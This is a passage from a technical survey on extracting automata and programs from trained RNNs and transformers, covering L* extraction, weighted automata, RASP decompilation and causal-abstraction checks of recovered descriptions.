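To answer a membership query, one only has to run the trained network on the string. Equivalence queries are much harder because there are infinitely many strings to compare. Weiss and colleagues answer them approximately by maintaining a second automaton, built from regions of the RNN's hidden space, and comparing it with the one L* proposes.

At first, the whole hidden space is a single region. The method explores both automata in parallel, shortest strings first, and looks for two kinds of conflict:

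- The network and the proposed automaton disagree about a string. That string is a counterexample, and L* receives it.
- Two strings reach the same region but different states of the proposed automaton. Some ending must then separate those two states, so the method adds it to both strings and runs the network on the results. If the network disagrees with the proposed automaton on either one, L* receives a counterexample. If not, the network itself treats the two strings differently, so the region is too coarse. A small classifier then splits it in two.

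The search stops when the two automata agree. Every counterexample is genuine because the network has processed that exact string. Every split has a concrete justification, and after a coarse first split into many regions, each later split adds only one, so the number of regions grows slowly.

These regions resemble an abstract domain, but the transitions between them are not sound, because the method follows only one hidden state from a region to determine where that region leads. Weiss and colleagues therefore note that agreement between the two automata does not guarantee that either is equivalent to the network.

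### Errors in networks with perfect scores

Weiss and colleagues first tested the method on the seven Tomita grammars, a standard set of regular languages whose automata have at most five states. They recovered the correct automaton from each network in under two seconds. They then trained 54 networks on larger, randomly generated automata and recovered the exact language from 36 of them.

The method also found mistakes that the test set had missed. One network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, had 100% accuracy on its 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the extraction found that the network also accepted "25.net", "5x.nem" and "2hs.net", none of which contains an @ sign. Random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds. The test strings came from the same process as the training strings, so they were unlikely to expose a mistake that the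 training strings had left uncorrected.

The extraction did not produce a usable automaton for this network. After about three minutes, L* built a 134-state automaton, but its accuracy on the training strings was close to chance, and the next refinement timed out. Weiss and colleagues suspect that the network had learned something too complicated for any small automaton to represent.

### Weighted automata and the Hankel matrix

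Language models assign probabilities to strings, so an automaton that only accepts or rejects cannot describe them fully. A weighted automaton gives every string w = w₁w₂…wₙ a number,

f(w) = α M(w₁) M(w₂) … M(wₙ) β.

Here α is a row of starting weights, one for each state, β is a column of final weights, and each symbol has a matrix M of transition weights. The matrices T(x) that update beliefs in a hidden Markov model are one example of such transition matrices.

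The Hankel matrix of f shows how many states such an automaton needs. It has a row for every possible beginning p of a string and a column for every possible ending s, and the entry is f(ps), the value of the two joined together. Take f to be 1 for an even number of a's and 0 for an odd number. With the empty string and "a" as both beginnings and endings, the matrix is:

| | (empty) | a |
|---|---|---|
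| **(empty)** | 1 | 0 |
| **a** | 0 | 1 |

The bottom-right entry is 1 because it stands for "aa". The matrix is the identity matrix, which has rank 2, meaning two linearly independent rows. Longer beginnings only repeat these two rows, so the full infinite matrix also has rank 2, and the smallest weighted automaton for f has two states.

In an automaton with d states, the beginning of a string affects the rest of the calculation only through d numbers, the weights it leaves on the states. Every row is therefore a weighted sum of d fixed rows, so the rank cannot exceed d. Conversely, if the rank is d, then d independent rows can serve as the states. The transition weights for a symbol then describe how adding that symbol to each chosen beginning changes its row. In the parity example, adding an "a" swaps the two rows, so M(a) swaps the two states.

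A weighted automaton can be much smaller than the automaton L* builds, because L* needs a state for each distinct row, while a weighted automaton needs only as many states as there are linearly independent rows (the rank). For example, if the string of n a's has probability (½)ⁿ⁺¹, all the rows are different, but each is half the one before. The rank is therefore 1, and a single state with a transition weight of ½ is enough.

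Spectral learning turns this theorem into an algorithm. It fills in a finite part of the matrix and chooses the states using singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the best approximation of a given rank. For each symbol x, it then computes the transitions from another matrix with entries f(pxs), where x sits between the beginning p and the ending s.

In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) examined a similar matrix for real language models. Its rows are beginnings of texts and its columns are continuations, but its entries are based on logarithms of next-token probabilities. The full matrix is far too large to construct, so they sampled up to 10,000 beginnings and 10,000 continuations. Low-rank matrices approximated these samples well, and continued to as the samples grew. This low-rank structure was absent at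 the start of training and emerged early.

These results do not give a number of states at which the description becomes exact. For OLMo-7b, the singular values decline as a power law with an exponent of about 0.54, so halving them takes about 3.6 times the rank. Because of the logarithm, low rank in this matrix does not yield a weighted automaton. Golowich and colleagues prove that low rank corresponds exactly to a different model, which updates a hidden vector with a separate affine operation for each token and then applies softmax. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) builds on this equivalence.

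### State machines from transformers

A transformer has no hidden state that it passes from one symbol to the next, so the method for RNNs does not apply directly. In *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024) first trained an RNN to imitate the transformer and then extracted an automaton from the RNN. When the transformer had learned the language perfectly, the automaton always agreed with the transformer.

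Their results for languages that the transformers failed to learn are harder to interpret. On parity, the transformer was right only 50.1% of the time, yet the extracted automaton agreed with it on 99.6% of strings, even though the RNN from which the automaton was extracted agreed with the transformer on only 49.9%. One possible explanation is that the transformer gave the same answer to nearly every string, which a one-state automaton could closely match. An agreement score therefore needs a baseline, such as the score for always giving the transformer's more common answer. Zhang and colleagues also found that automata for poorly learned languages had about 30 states, while the correct ones typically have fewer than 10. They interpret this as a sign that the transformers memorised patterns.

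Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, argue that the intermediate RNN is unnecessary and that it ties the automaton's states to the RNN's activations instead of the transformer's. They use the transformer's activations just before its output as the hidden space, and extract a Moore machine, an automaton in which every state has a label, such as "accept", "reject" or the name of the state itself. They trained one-layer transformers on strings of 32 symbols and tested them on strings of 100. For five of their seven languages, they recovered the correct machine in all three runs.

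This method can mislead, as it did on parity. In two of three runs, it extracted the correct two-state machine because the search explores short strings first, and the transformers were right on those. Near the end of the long strings, however, the transformers did no better than chance, and the machines extracted in the three runs matched their answers only half the time. The correct machines therefore described the intended language rather than what the networks compute.

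The opposite happened when Adriaensen and Maene trained transformers only on valid strings. For the language of strings consisting entirely of 1s, the training data contained no 0s, so nothing in training taught the transformer the "garbage" state that a string enters when it breaks the rules. The transformer got every prediction wrong in the last ten positions of the test strings. The extracted machine matched those predictions perfectly, and its lack of a garbage state showed why they were wrong.

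Theory can indicate which automata to expect. Li and Cotterell (2025), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, prove that transformers with fixed precision and no position information recognise exactly the languages of "partially ordered" automata, which never return to a state after leaving it. These languages are the r-trivial problems, the easiest of the four levels of state tracking. The parity automaton is not partially ordered, since it keeps switching between "even" and "odd".

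Trained transformers matched this prediction. Li and Cotterell trained them on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. On each of the five partially ordered languages, at least one run was 100% accurate. The best run on parity reached 52.1%, and the best on (01)*, which consists of repetitions of "01", reached 87.7%. A linear probe could separate the automaton's states for two languages the transformers had learned, but even a nonlinear probe could not fully separate them for one language the transformers had not learned.

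Adriaensen and Maene's transformers did learn (01)*, with 99.6% accuracy, but they had position information and were tested on strings only about three times as long as the training strings. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* found that transformers with the same kind of position information kept working up to roughly ten times the training length, while those without it got worse as soon as strings exceeded the training length. An extracted automaton, like any other recovered update rule, may therefore match the network only on strings up to some length.

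### A proposed reduction for language models

In *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) propose a more general method. They rewrite a transformer as an RNN, use spectral learning to turn the RNN into a weighted automaton, and test statistically whether a model's outputs match an automaton's. Their transformer has a single attention layer and no position information, and it outputs one number.

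The first step relies on the fact that attention computes a weighted average. If q is the query and token j has key kⱼ and value vⱼ, an RNN can read the tokens in order and keep two running totals:

Z = exp(q·k₁) + exp(q·k₂) + …

N = v₁ exp(q·k₁) + v₂ exp(q·k₂) + …

The attention output is N/Z. The published formulas divide by Z twice, once in the update, which turns N into an average, and again at the end. Removing the final division corrects this.

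More seriously, the query q is computed from the last token, so it changes as the text grows. Suppose tokens A, B and C have keys 0, ln 2 and 0, and values 1, 1 and 0, respectively. The query is 1 when the last token is A or B, and 2 when it is C.

| String | Query | Z | N | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| AAC | 2 | 3 | 2 | ⅔ |
| BC | 2 | 5 | 4 | ⅘ |

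The RNN holds the same totals after AA as after B, but the correct outputs differ when C follows, so no update rule could produce both from those totals. The construction therefore gives a separate RNN for each query rather than one for all positions. A single RNN can handle one layer if it keeps a pair of totals for every token that could come last. With 50,000 tokens and vectors of 768 numbers, that takes about 38 million numbers. In a deeper transformer, later queries depend on the whole preceding text, so even these totals would not be enough.

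The second step does not need the RNN, because spectral learning uses only the function's values, which one can get by running the transformer. But for some very simple attention layers, no finite weighted automaton computes exactly the same function. Suppose a layer gives all tokens equal weight and outputs the fraction of them that are a's. If the beginnings are an "a" followed by i b's and the endings are j b's, the matrix entries are 1/(1 + i + j), which form the Hilbert matrix. Every finite square block from its top-left corner has full rank, so an exact automaton would need infinitely many states.

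Agarwal and colleagues therefore approximate the function on strings up to a maximum length θ, and the matrix grows extremely quickly with θ. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and θ = 2, there are

1 + 50,000 + 50,000² = 2,500,050,001

possible beginnings and as many endings, so the matrix has about 6.25 × 10¹⁸ entries. At four bytes each, they would take up 25 billion gigabytes. The algorithm also needs another matrix of the same size for each of the 50,000 tokens. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that this cost has kept them from trying the method on real transformers.

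The identity test compares a known distribution Q, given by a weighted automaton, with samples from an unknown distribution P, such as a language model's outputs. The distance between them is the sum of |P(w) − Q(w)| over all strings w. The test first chooses a length θ that strings from Q rarely exceed. It rejects P if too many samples are longer than θ, and otherwise applies an existing test to the strings of length at most θ.

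If the distance between P and Q is at most ε, the probabilities of any event under P and Q differ by at most ε/2. A successful test would therefore show that if the automaton never produces a forbidden phrase, the model produces one with probability at most ε/2.

But the theorem states that the algorithm accepts whenever the distance is below ε and rejects whenever it is above. No finite number of samples is enough to guarantee this, because distances just below and just above ε look almost the same. The proof also assumes that if long strings contribute little to the distance, short strings must too, which does not follow. A weaker version, with a gap between the distances it must accept and those it must reject, could still work, but the number of samples needed grows almost in proportion to the number of possible strings, which is about 10⁴⁷ for texts of up to ten tokens.

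### When no small automaton exists

Some languages are not regular, so no finite automaton describes them. Balanced brackets are one example, because checking them requires counting the open brackets, and that number has no limit. Weiss and colleagues trained two RNNs on balanced brackets nested up to 11 levels deep. Each automaton that L* produced was correct only up to some depth, and each counterexample typically raised that depth by one. The automata had reached a depth of 8 when the time limit ended the process. Extraction also revealed an unbalanced string that one network wrongly accepted, although that network had classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly.

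Every RNN on a real computer is a finite automaton, because its hidden state has finitely many bits. A hidden state of 100 numbers with 32 bits each has 2³²⁰⁰ possible values. An automaton of that size would be useless, so extraction depends on most differences between hidden states not affecting the output. When a network has learned its language imperfectly, small irregularities do affect the output, and L* adds states to reproduce each one. Weiss and colleagues report that this process can produce automata with over 30,000 states. Large vocabularies are a further problem for language models. With 50,000 possible tokens, an automaton needs about 6 × 10¹⁸ states just to remember the last four tokens.

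The equivalence check remains incomplete even when the automaton is small. If two automata with m and n states differ, they differ on some string of at most m + n − 2 symbols. For two ten-state automata with three symbols, one could therefore check whether they are equivalent by testing all strings of up to 18 symbols, about 581 million in total. But this works for a network only if one knows that it behaves like an automaton with at most ten states, and no such bound is given for a network. The search by Weiss and colleagues chooses strings more cleverly than random sampling does, but it still runs the network on only finitely many.

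### Checking the extracted automaton

When extraction yields a small automaton, a model checker can examine all of its behaviour. Suppose we want to know whether an email recogniser accepts only strings that contain an @ sign. A second automaton with two states, "no @ yet" and "@ seen", can track this property. The checker runs the two together and records every pair of states they can reach. If the extracted automaton has 20 states, there are at most 40 pairs. The property holds for strings of every length unless one of the reachable pairs combines an accepting state with "no @ yet".

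If the checker finds a violation, it produces a string to test on the network. If it finds none, it has proved the property only for the automaton, and the network could still differ from the automaton on a string not tested during extraction.

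## How is a program extracted from a trained transformer?

A transformer processes every position at once, in a fixed number of layers, so a program that operates on whole sequences describes it more naturally than an automaton does. RASP is a small programming language designed for writing such programs. In 2026, researchers used a dialect of RASP to convert ordinary small transformers into readable programs, some only a few lines long.

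### RASP

After working on extracting automata from recurrent networks, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language, in *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021). Every variable in RASP holds a sequence with one value per position. For the input "hey", `tokens` is [h, e, y] and `indices` is [0, 1, 2].

Elementwise operations work on each position separately, so `indices + 1` gives [1, 2, 3]. They correspond to the feed-forward network in each transformer layer, which also handles each position on its own.

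Two operations, which together correspond to attention, move information between positions. `select` compares every pair of positions and records which pairs meet a condition. `aggregate` then gives each position the average of the values at the positions selected for it. To reverse "hey", `select` pairs each position with the one at the opposite end, and `aggregate` copies the letters across to give "yeh".

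RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. A RASP program for a task gives an upper bound on the layers and attention heads (separate attention operations that run in parallel within a layer) the task requires. Weiss and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to reproduce both the answers and the attention patterns of one of their programs, and it reached 99.9% accuracy. A transformer can therefore carry out such a program, but ordinary training doesn't provide target attention patterns.

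In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) extracted the following program from a transformer trained to find the most frequent letter in a string. The transformer was trained only on answers. The variable names here are simplified.

1. `shares = aggregate(token)`
2. `scores = project(shares, identity matrix)`
3. `prediction = softmax(scores)`

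The program is written in D-RASP, the paper's dialect of RASP, in which `aggregate` can weight positions unequally, as real attention does. Here `aggregate` has no `select`, so it weights all positions equally. `token` represents each symbol as a list of zeros with a single 1 in that symbol's place, and averaging these lists gives each symbol's share of the text so far.

Suppose the input is a start marker, the letters o, b, r, o, and a separator. At the separator, "o" has a share of 2/6 and every other symbol has 1/6. Line 2 ignores the two markers and multiplies the letters' shares by 10,000, giving "o" a score of about 3,333 and "b" and "r" about 1,667 each. Softmax then puts practically all of the probability on "o". If line 2 didn't ignore the markers, they would tie with the letter in a one-letter string.

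### Short programs and longer inputs

Researchers became interested in RASP partly because it seemed to predict when transformers would answer correctly on inputs longer than those in training (length generalisation). *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) conjectures that transformers tend to generalise in this way on exactly the tasks that have a simple program in RASP-L, a dialect that restricts how programs use positions. The paper gives such programs for counting and copying strings without repeated symbols, among other tasks.

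*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this for an idealised learner. For each length n, the learner picks a transformer that is correct on all inputs up to length n/2 and has a near-minimal complexity penalty. The penalty covers the number of layers and heads, the numerical precision, the size of the weights and attention between distant positions. If a single mechanism of a suitable kind computes the function at every length, then for large enough n the chosen transformer is correct on all inputs up to length n. To show that particular tasks qualify, the researchers wrote programs for them in C-RASP, a dialect of RASP whose programs compute and compare counts.

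Ordinary training does not follow this procedure, but experimental results match the prediction. In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026), transformers stayed accurate beyond the training lengths on regular languages that C-RASP can express, and lost accuracy on the others as inputs got longer.

These results are about which functions transformers learn. A transformer could still give the right answers at every length without using the short program, so researchers needed a way to extract the program from the network.

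### Compilers and readable networks

Compiling a program into a transformer is easier than extracting one. *Tracr* (2023) compiles a RASP program into transformer weights, which gives researchers networks whose mechanism they already know. The blog post *Decompiling Tracr Transformers* describes an attempt to train a model to reverse this step, using randomly generated programs paired with their compiled weights. But a decompiler trained this way learns only from compiled weights, which may not resemble those that ordinary training produces.

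Another approach restricts the network's design before training. In 2023, *Learning Transformer Programs* introduced a modified transformer that researchers can train in the usual way and then convert automatically into a readable program. *Weights to Code* (2026) extracts programs from a similar design called the Discrete Transformer. Both methods work only on networks designed for conversion.

*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPS, a system that extracts programs from small recurrent networks. MIPS turns a trained network into a finite-state machine whose states are whole numbers, searches for logical or arithmetic formulas that reproduce the machine's updates, and writes the result as Python. Without any human-written code to imitate, it found working programs for 32 of 62 tasks that a recurrent network can learn. GPT-4, then a leading language model,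 solved 30 of the tasks by writing programs directly. MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 did not.

### Rewriting a transformer exactly

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues start from ordinary transformers like GPT-2, a language model from 2019. These have absolute positions, which means that the network adds a learned vector for each position to the vector for each token. The vector x at a position is therefore

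x = E token + P pos,

where E and P are the tables of token and position vectors. An attention head scores how strongly position i attends to position j by computing xᵢᵀ Qᵀ K xⱼ, where Q and K are learned matrices. Expanding the sum gives four terms:

tokenᵢᵀ (EᵀQᵀKE) tokenⱼ + tokenᵢᵀ (EᵀQᵀKP) posⱼ + posᵢᵀ (PᵀQᵀKE) tokenⱼ + posᵢᵀ (PᵀQᵀKP) posⱼ

Each term becomes one `select` line, which makes the weights readable. The entries of Q and K mean nothing individually, but EᵀQᵀKE has a row and a column for every token, so each entry measures how strongly, for instance, an "a" attends to a "b".

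The head then averages the vectors x using its attention weights. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so this step becomes two `aggregate` lines, one for tokens and one for positions. The feed-forward network becomes an elementwise operation, and each variable contributes to the output scores through a `project` line. A transformer with one layer and one head becomes a 13-line program.

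Layer normalisation prevents the sum from splitting into separate terms, because it divides by a standard deviation that depends on all the variables together. Huang and colleagues replace the standard deviation with a constant. They prove that any GPT-2-style transformer with this change has a D-RASP program with exactly the same outputs. For an ordinary transformer, they train the constants to keep its outputs as close as possible to the original ones, then check how often the predictions still agree. If the agreement is too low, the method fails at this step.

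The exact program grows exponentially with depth. In a transformer with four heads per layer, the first layer starts with two variables, `token` and `pos`. Each head makes a new version of both, which brings the total to 10. Huang and colleagues also split the feed-forward network into a separate operation for each input, which doubles the total to 20. Every later layer also multiplies the number of variables by 10, so the fourth layer starts with 2,000. Each of its four heads needs a `select` line for every pair of variables, which adds 16 million lines. The whole four-layer program has 16,201,616 lines, compared with 56 for a one-layer transformer with four heads.

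### Pruning and naming

Most of these lines have little or no effect on the output. To find the ones that do, Huang and colleagues attach an adjustable gate to each connection in the network. Closing a gate replaces the activation that passes through it with a constant, which carries no information about the input. This resembles activation patching, except that the replacement is a learned constant. Training adjusts the gates and constants to minimise

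(KL divergence between the original and pruned outputs) + λ × (expected number of open connections).

A larger λ gives a shorter program that matches the model less well.

Pruning from coarse to fine avoids writing out all 16 million lines. It first removes connections between whole heads and feed-forward networks, each of which stands for many lines. It then removes individual paths through the remaining network, and finally individual `select` comparisons. Huang and colleagues repeat this with different values of λ and keep the shortest program that matches the model on at least 90% of inputs. A program matches on an input if it makes the same prediction as the model at every position on which they trained the model.

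The remaining lines still contain learned matrices. Huang and colleagues try to replace each one with a simple operation, or primitive, from a library. If a matrix has large values only on its diagonal, for example, they can use `k==q`, which selects positions where the two variables are equal. If the large values are one step off the diagonal, `k==q-1` selects the previous position. They accept a primitive if the match stays at or above 95% of its earlier level. There are also primitives for feed-forward networks, such as "harden", which sets the largest entry in a list to 1 and the rest to 0.

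Primitives replaced only 34% of the `select` operations, 30% of the `project` operations and 19% of the feed-forward ones. For the others, Huang and colleagues simplify the matrix by pushing its entries towards zero and whole numbers, or show typical inputs with their outputs. Although the extraction is automatic, a person then has to work out what each of these operations does.

### Which models became programs

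Huang and colleagues trained models with one, two or four layers on 11 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and copying, and 17 regular languages. The training inputs had at most 50 symbols and the test inputs up to 150. For each task, they selected the model that generalised best to longer inputs. They counted a model as generalising if it handled at least 90% of inputs with 101 to 150 symbols correctly.

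| | Tasks | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic, model generalised | 8 | 8 |
| Algorithmic, model did not generalise | 3 | 0 |
| Formal language, model generalised | 14 | 9 |
| Formal language, model did not generalise | 3 | 0 |

The three algorithmic failures were parity, binary addition and copying strings with repeated symbols.

On the task of finding the most frequent letter, for example, the program for a four-layer model shrank from 16,201,616 lines to 3, the same 3 that came out of the one-layer model. A separate test used ten one-layer models trained from different random starting points. Pruning left seven different sets of connections, but all of them gave this same program, so the same computation was in different places in different models.

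Some of the successes are less impressive. Three of the nine programs for formal languages use no attention. The one for strings of 1s is a constant, and the other two look up which symbols may follow the current one. Replacing matrices with primitives also took one model for interleaved majority votes from 92% to 80% and one for counting from 94% to 86%. Both fell below the 90% threshold, but another model for each task stayed above it.

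The copying program is more informative because its mechanism explains a limit on what the model can do. The model reads a string without repeats, such as 1 3 4 2, and has to write it out again. At every position, the program first stores the preceding symbol. After the model has written 3, the program selects the position where 3 is stored, which is the position of the 4, and outputs 4. Researchers had already found this mechanism, called an induction head, in language models. If 3 occurred twice in the string, the program would select two positions and could not determine which symbol comes next, which fits the model's failure on strings with repeated symbols.

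A task does not determine which program a model uses. When individual symbols could repeat but pairs of neighbouring symbols could not, a model partway through training matched the two symbols of a pair with separate `select` operations and added the results. By the end of training, it used a feed-forward network to combine three symbols into one variable. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, wrote six different RASP algorithms that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, four based on sorting and two on counting. All six give the right answers, so a person could not identify the algorithm from its output alone.

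### A program for brackets

The program for balanced brackets nested at most four deep is short enough to follow by hand. At each position, the model has to determine which symbols may come next: an opening bracket, a closing bracket or the end of the string. A finite automaton for this language would need five states to record the depth, from zero to four. The recovered program uses averages instead:

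1. `shares = aggregate(token)`
2. `new_shares = elementwise_op(shares)`
3. `scores = project(new_shares, identity matrix)`
4. `prediction = sigmoid(scores)`

Sigmoid gives a separate yes-or-no answer for each possible next symbol, because several may be allowed at once.

Line 1 computes the shares of the start marker, opening brackets and closing brackets. A share alone does not give a depth, since half of a text could be one bracket or fifty. But every string has exactly one start marker, so its share is the value of one symbol. The depth is

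(share of "(" − share of ")") / (share of the start marker).

The elementwise operation in line 2 is a learned network that did not match any primitive. On the sample inputs that Huang and colleagues examined, it allows "(" when the depth is below 4, ")" when the depth is above 0, and the end of the string when the depth is exactly 0. Here is how the program runs on the string (((()))).

| Text so far | Start marker | "(" | ")" | Depth | Allowed next |
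|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | "(" or end |
| ( | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | "(" or ")" |
| (( | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 2 | "(" or ")" |
| ((( | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 | 3 | "(" or ")" |
| (((( | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0 | 4 | ")" |
| (((() | 1/6 | 4/6 | 1/6 | 3 | "(" or ")" |
| (((()) | 1/7 | 4/7 | 2/7 | 2 | "(" or ")" |
| (((())) | 1/8 | 4/8 | 3/8 | 1 | "(" or ")" |
| (((()))) | 1/9 | 4/9 | 4/9 | 0 | "(" or end |

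The program matches the model on 99% of the test strings. Its formula also suggests that the mechanism might fail on long strings. After 150 brackets, one level of depth changes the difference between the shares by only 1/151, and this change shrinks as the string grows. A network with limited precision must eventually confuse neighbouring depths, although it would be correct with exact arithmetic.

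The models for maximum depths of 2 and 12 use more complicated versions of this program. The depth-2 model, for example, weights opening and closing brackets differently when it averages them, then corrects for the imbalance in later steps. A programmer would be unlikely to write this, so the extraction evidently captures some details of the particular model.

### Does failure mean there is no short program?

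Huang and colleagues argue that nobody should expect to decompile a model that fails on longer inputs. Such a model may rely on rules of thumb that no short program captures, so they regard the failure to decompile it as a finding about transformers, not a shortcoming of the method. Their main results support this. In their algorithmic comparison, they could decompile all the models that generalised and none of the others. When they pruned the failed models without changing layer normalisation, most still needed a large share of their connections.

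The five generalising language models that did not decompile are harder to explain this way. For one of them, Huang and colleagues point to earlier theory that C-RASP cannot express the language. But another, the model for brackets nested at most three deep, was right on every test string, and a short program for its task exists, because changing the 4 in the depth rule to a 3 produces one. The model may use a different mechanism, or it may use a simple one that relies on the division in layer normalisation. D-RASP could express that division as an elementwise operation, but the translation replaces it with a constant, and the method failed at this step. We therefore can't tell from this result which explanation is right.

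Whether a model could be decompiled also depended on the test inputs. Six models were almost perfect on strings of up to 50 symbols but did badly on longer ones. In the original test, a program also had to reproduce these models' wrong answers on long strings. When Huang and colleagues instead required a match only up to 50 symbols, three of the six could be decompiled. For the other three, the match was close to zero even on short strings.

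The link between generalisation and decompilation was looser when Huang and colleagues trained ten models per algorithmic task from different random starting points.

| Task | Models that generalised | Models decompiled |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent letter | 10 | 10 |
| Binary majority | 10 | 10 |
| Sorting | 10 | 10 |
| Copying, no repeated symbols | 7 | 7 |
| Copying, no repeated pairs | 10 | 7 |
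| Reversing | 8 | 9 |
| Counting | 1 | 1 |
| Interleaved majority | 0 | 2 |

Generalising well makes decompilation more likely but is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. Decompilation failed on at least three models that generalised and succeeded on at least three that did not.

A successful extraction is stronger evidence than a failed one because it produces a program that anyone can run and compare with the model. A failure shows only that one search, in one language, found no matching program that was short enough. Showing that a model has no short program would require ruling out every program up to a given length, which Huang and colleagues do not attempt. Their reading of the failures is plausible for parity and addition, where the models did poorly even on inputs of moderate length, but much less so for the brackets.

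### Exact counts, and no "unknown"

All these models are small, with at most four layers and vectors of at most 256 numbers, and each learned a single task. Most current language models represent positions differently from these models. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a short program, since it has to store grammar and facts about the world. They think such a model might contain short programs for particular subtasks, as the induction heads in real language models suggest, but they have not tested this.

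The recovered programs compute with values such as the proportion of symbols that are a given letter, the previous symbol, or the depth of a bracket. Like an abstract description, these values leave out detail; the proportions in the bracket program, for example, do not record the order of the brackets. But each is an exact value for one input, rather than a set of possible values.

Two primitives come closest to having a third truth value. The first outputs the symbol that makes up nearly all of a mixture, or "none of them" if no symbol does. With a threshold of 0.9, a mixture of 60% a's and 40% b's would give "none of them". The second compares the numbers of 0s and 1s and has an extra output for a tie. Neither "none of them" nor a tie means "unknown" in Kleene's sense, because each is a definite fact about symbols the model has already read. One of the programs for interleaved majority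 votes uses both primitives, but it applies the first to single symbols, where "none of them" can never occur.

No recovered program has been shown to include an explicit "unknown" value. The models had little need to learn one, because the input in their tasks always contained all the information required for the correct answer.

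## How can we tell whether a recovered description is what the network computes?

A probe's readings, an extracted automaton and a decompiled program are all claims about a network. Researchers check such claims in four main ways. They compare the description's outputs with the network's on sample inputs, test whether the description's variables can be read from the network's hidden states, change those variables inside the network to see whether the output changes as predicted, or prove a bound on the mismatch for every input in a region. The later checks are generally more demanding, but a wrong or empty description can pass any one of them.

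### Matching outputs and readable variables

A description can give the same outputs as the network but be wrong about how the network computes them. For example, Sun and Toneva's sorting programs check lists of numbers and give the same answers as a network that counts, but the network never forms a sorted list.

Reading the variables from hidden states would rule out some of these descriptions, but a powerful probe can find variables that the network never computed. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that a transformer with random, untrained weights gives every input a different hidden state with probability 1, assuming exact arithmetic. The hidden states therefore retain all the information in the input, and a powerful enough probe could use them to compute the sorted list, the count, or any other function of the input. Untrained baselines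 and Jin and Rinard's altered Karel languages are attempts to guard against this.

A simple probe may be able to read a variable that the network doesn't use to compute its output. Suppose a network copies a number into two neurons and uses only the first. A probe can read the number from the second neuron, but overwriting that neuron doesn't change the output.

### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention is a form of activation patching in which an algorithm predicts the result of each swap. Sutter and colleagues use a task with four objects, a, b, c and d, where the network must determine whether "a = b" and "c = d" have the same truth value. One possible algorithm evaluates each equality separately and then compares the results. Here numbers stand in for the objects.

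| | a, b, c, d | a = b | c = d | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base input | 1, 1, 2, 3 | true | false | no |
| Source input | 4, 5, 6, 6 | false | true | no |
| Base input, with "a = b" from the source | 1, 1, 2, 3 | false | false | yes |

To test the algorithm, the experimenter picks the part of the hidden state that supposedly encodes "a = b", copies it from the source run into the base run, and checks whether the network now answers "yes". The network can't pass by repeating either original answer, because both were "no". *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) defines interchange intervention accuracy as the proportion of swaps for which the algorithm and the network give the same output. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes a network that is always right on ordinary inputs but fails some swaps.

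The theory behind these tests is causal abstraction. An alignment assigns each variable of the algorithm its own group of neurons, along with a map from their activations to the variable's value. It can leave some neurons out. Together these maps form a function τ that translates a state of the network into a state of the algorithm. If I is an intervention on the network and ω(I) is the corresponding intervention on the algorithm, *Causal Abstraction* requires that

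τ(state of the network under I) = state of the algorithm under ω(I)

for every intervention that has a counterpart. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this equation alone does not determine where in the network each variable is. The alignment's separate groups of neurons supply that information.

Real networks often spread a variable over many neurons. In an example from *Causal Abstraction*, two neurons encode two truth values along axes tilted by 20 degrees, so neither neuron corresponds to one value. To swap one value, the experimenter has to undo the rotation, make the swap and reapply the rotation. Distributed alignment search, a widely used method, trains a rotation until the swaps have the effects the algorithm predicts.

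### Maps that fit any network

Training the map creates the same problem as training a probe, because the map itself might do the computation. Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it. Their main assumptions are that each hidden state identifies the input and that every output is reachable from every layer. The map can then run the algorithm itself and use the network only as storage. It works out the algorithm's variables from the hidden state and, after a swap, supplies whatever hidden state makes the remaining layers give the required answer.

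Their experiments show that training can find such maps. The models had to complete sentences like "Ana and Ben went to the shop. Ben gave a bag to" with the right name. The algorithm had one internal variable, for the order in which the names appear. With a complex enough map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% on language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. It was also nearly perfect at every stage of training for a model with 410 million parameters, although that model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only once the model was fully trained.

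The theorem does not apply if the map is restricted to linear functions, but this restriction assumes that the network encodes its variables linearly. Testing on new kinds of input also helps. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, their complex map did badly. It evidently depended on the names themselves, although it was supposed to capture only their order. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) suggests other partial safeguards, such as requiring a separate group of neurons for each variable and changing several variables at once. A high score is also more convincing if the same search fails on an untrained network.

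### Equality and containment

Causal abstraction compares two routes to the same place. One runs the network and then translates the result, and the other translates first and then runs the algorithm. Abstract interpretation compares the same two routes, but it requires containment where causal abstraction requires equality. For a set S of concrete states,

α(F(S)) ⊑ F#(α(S)),

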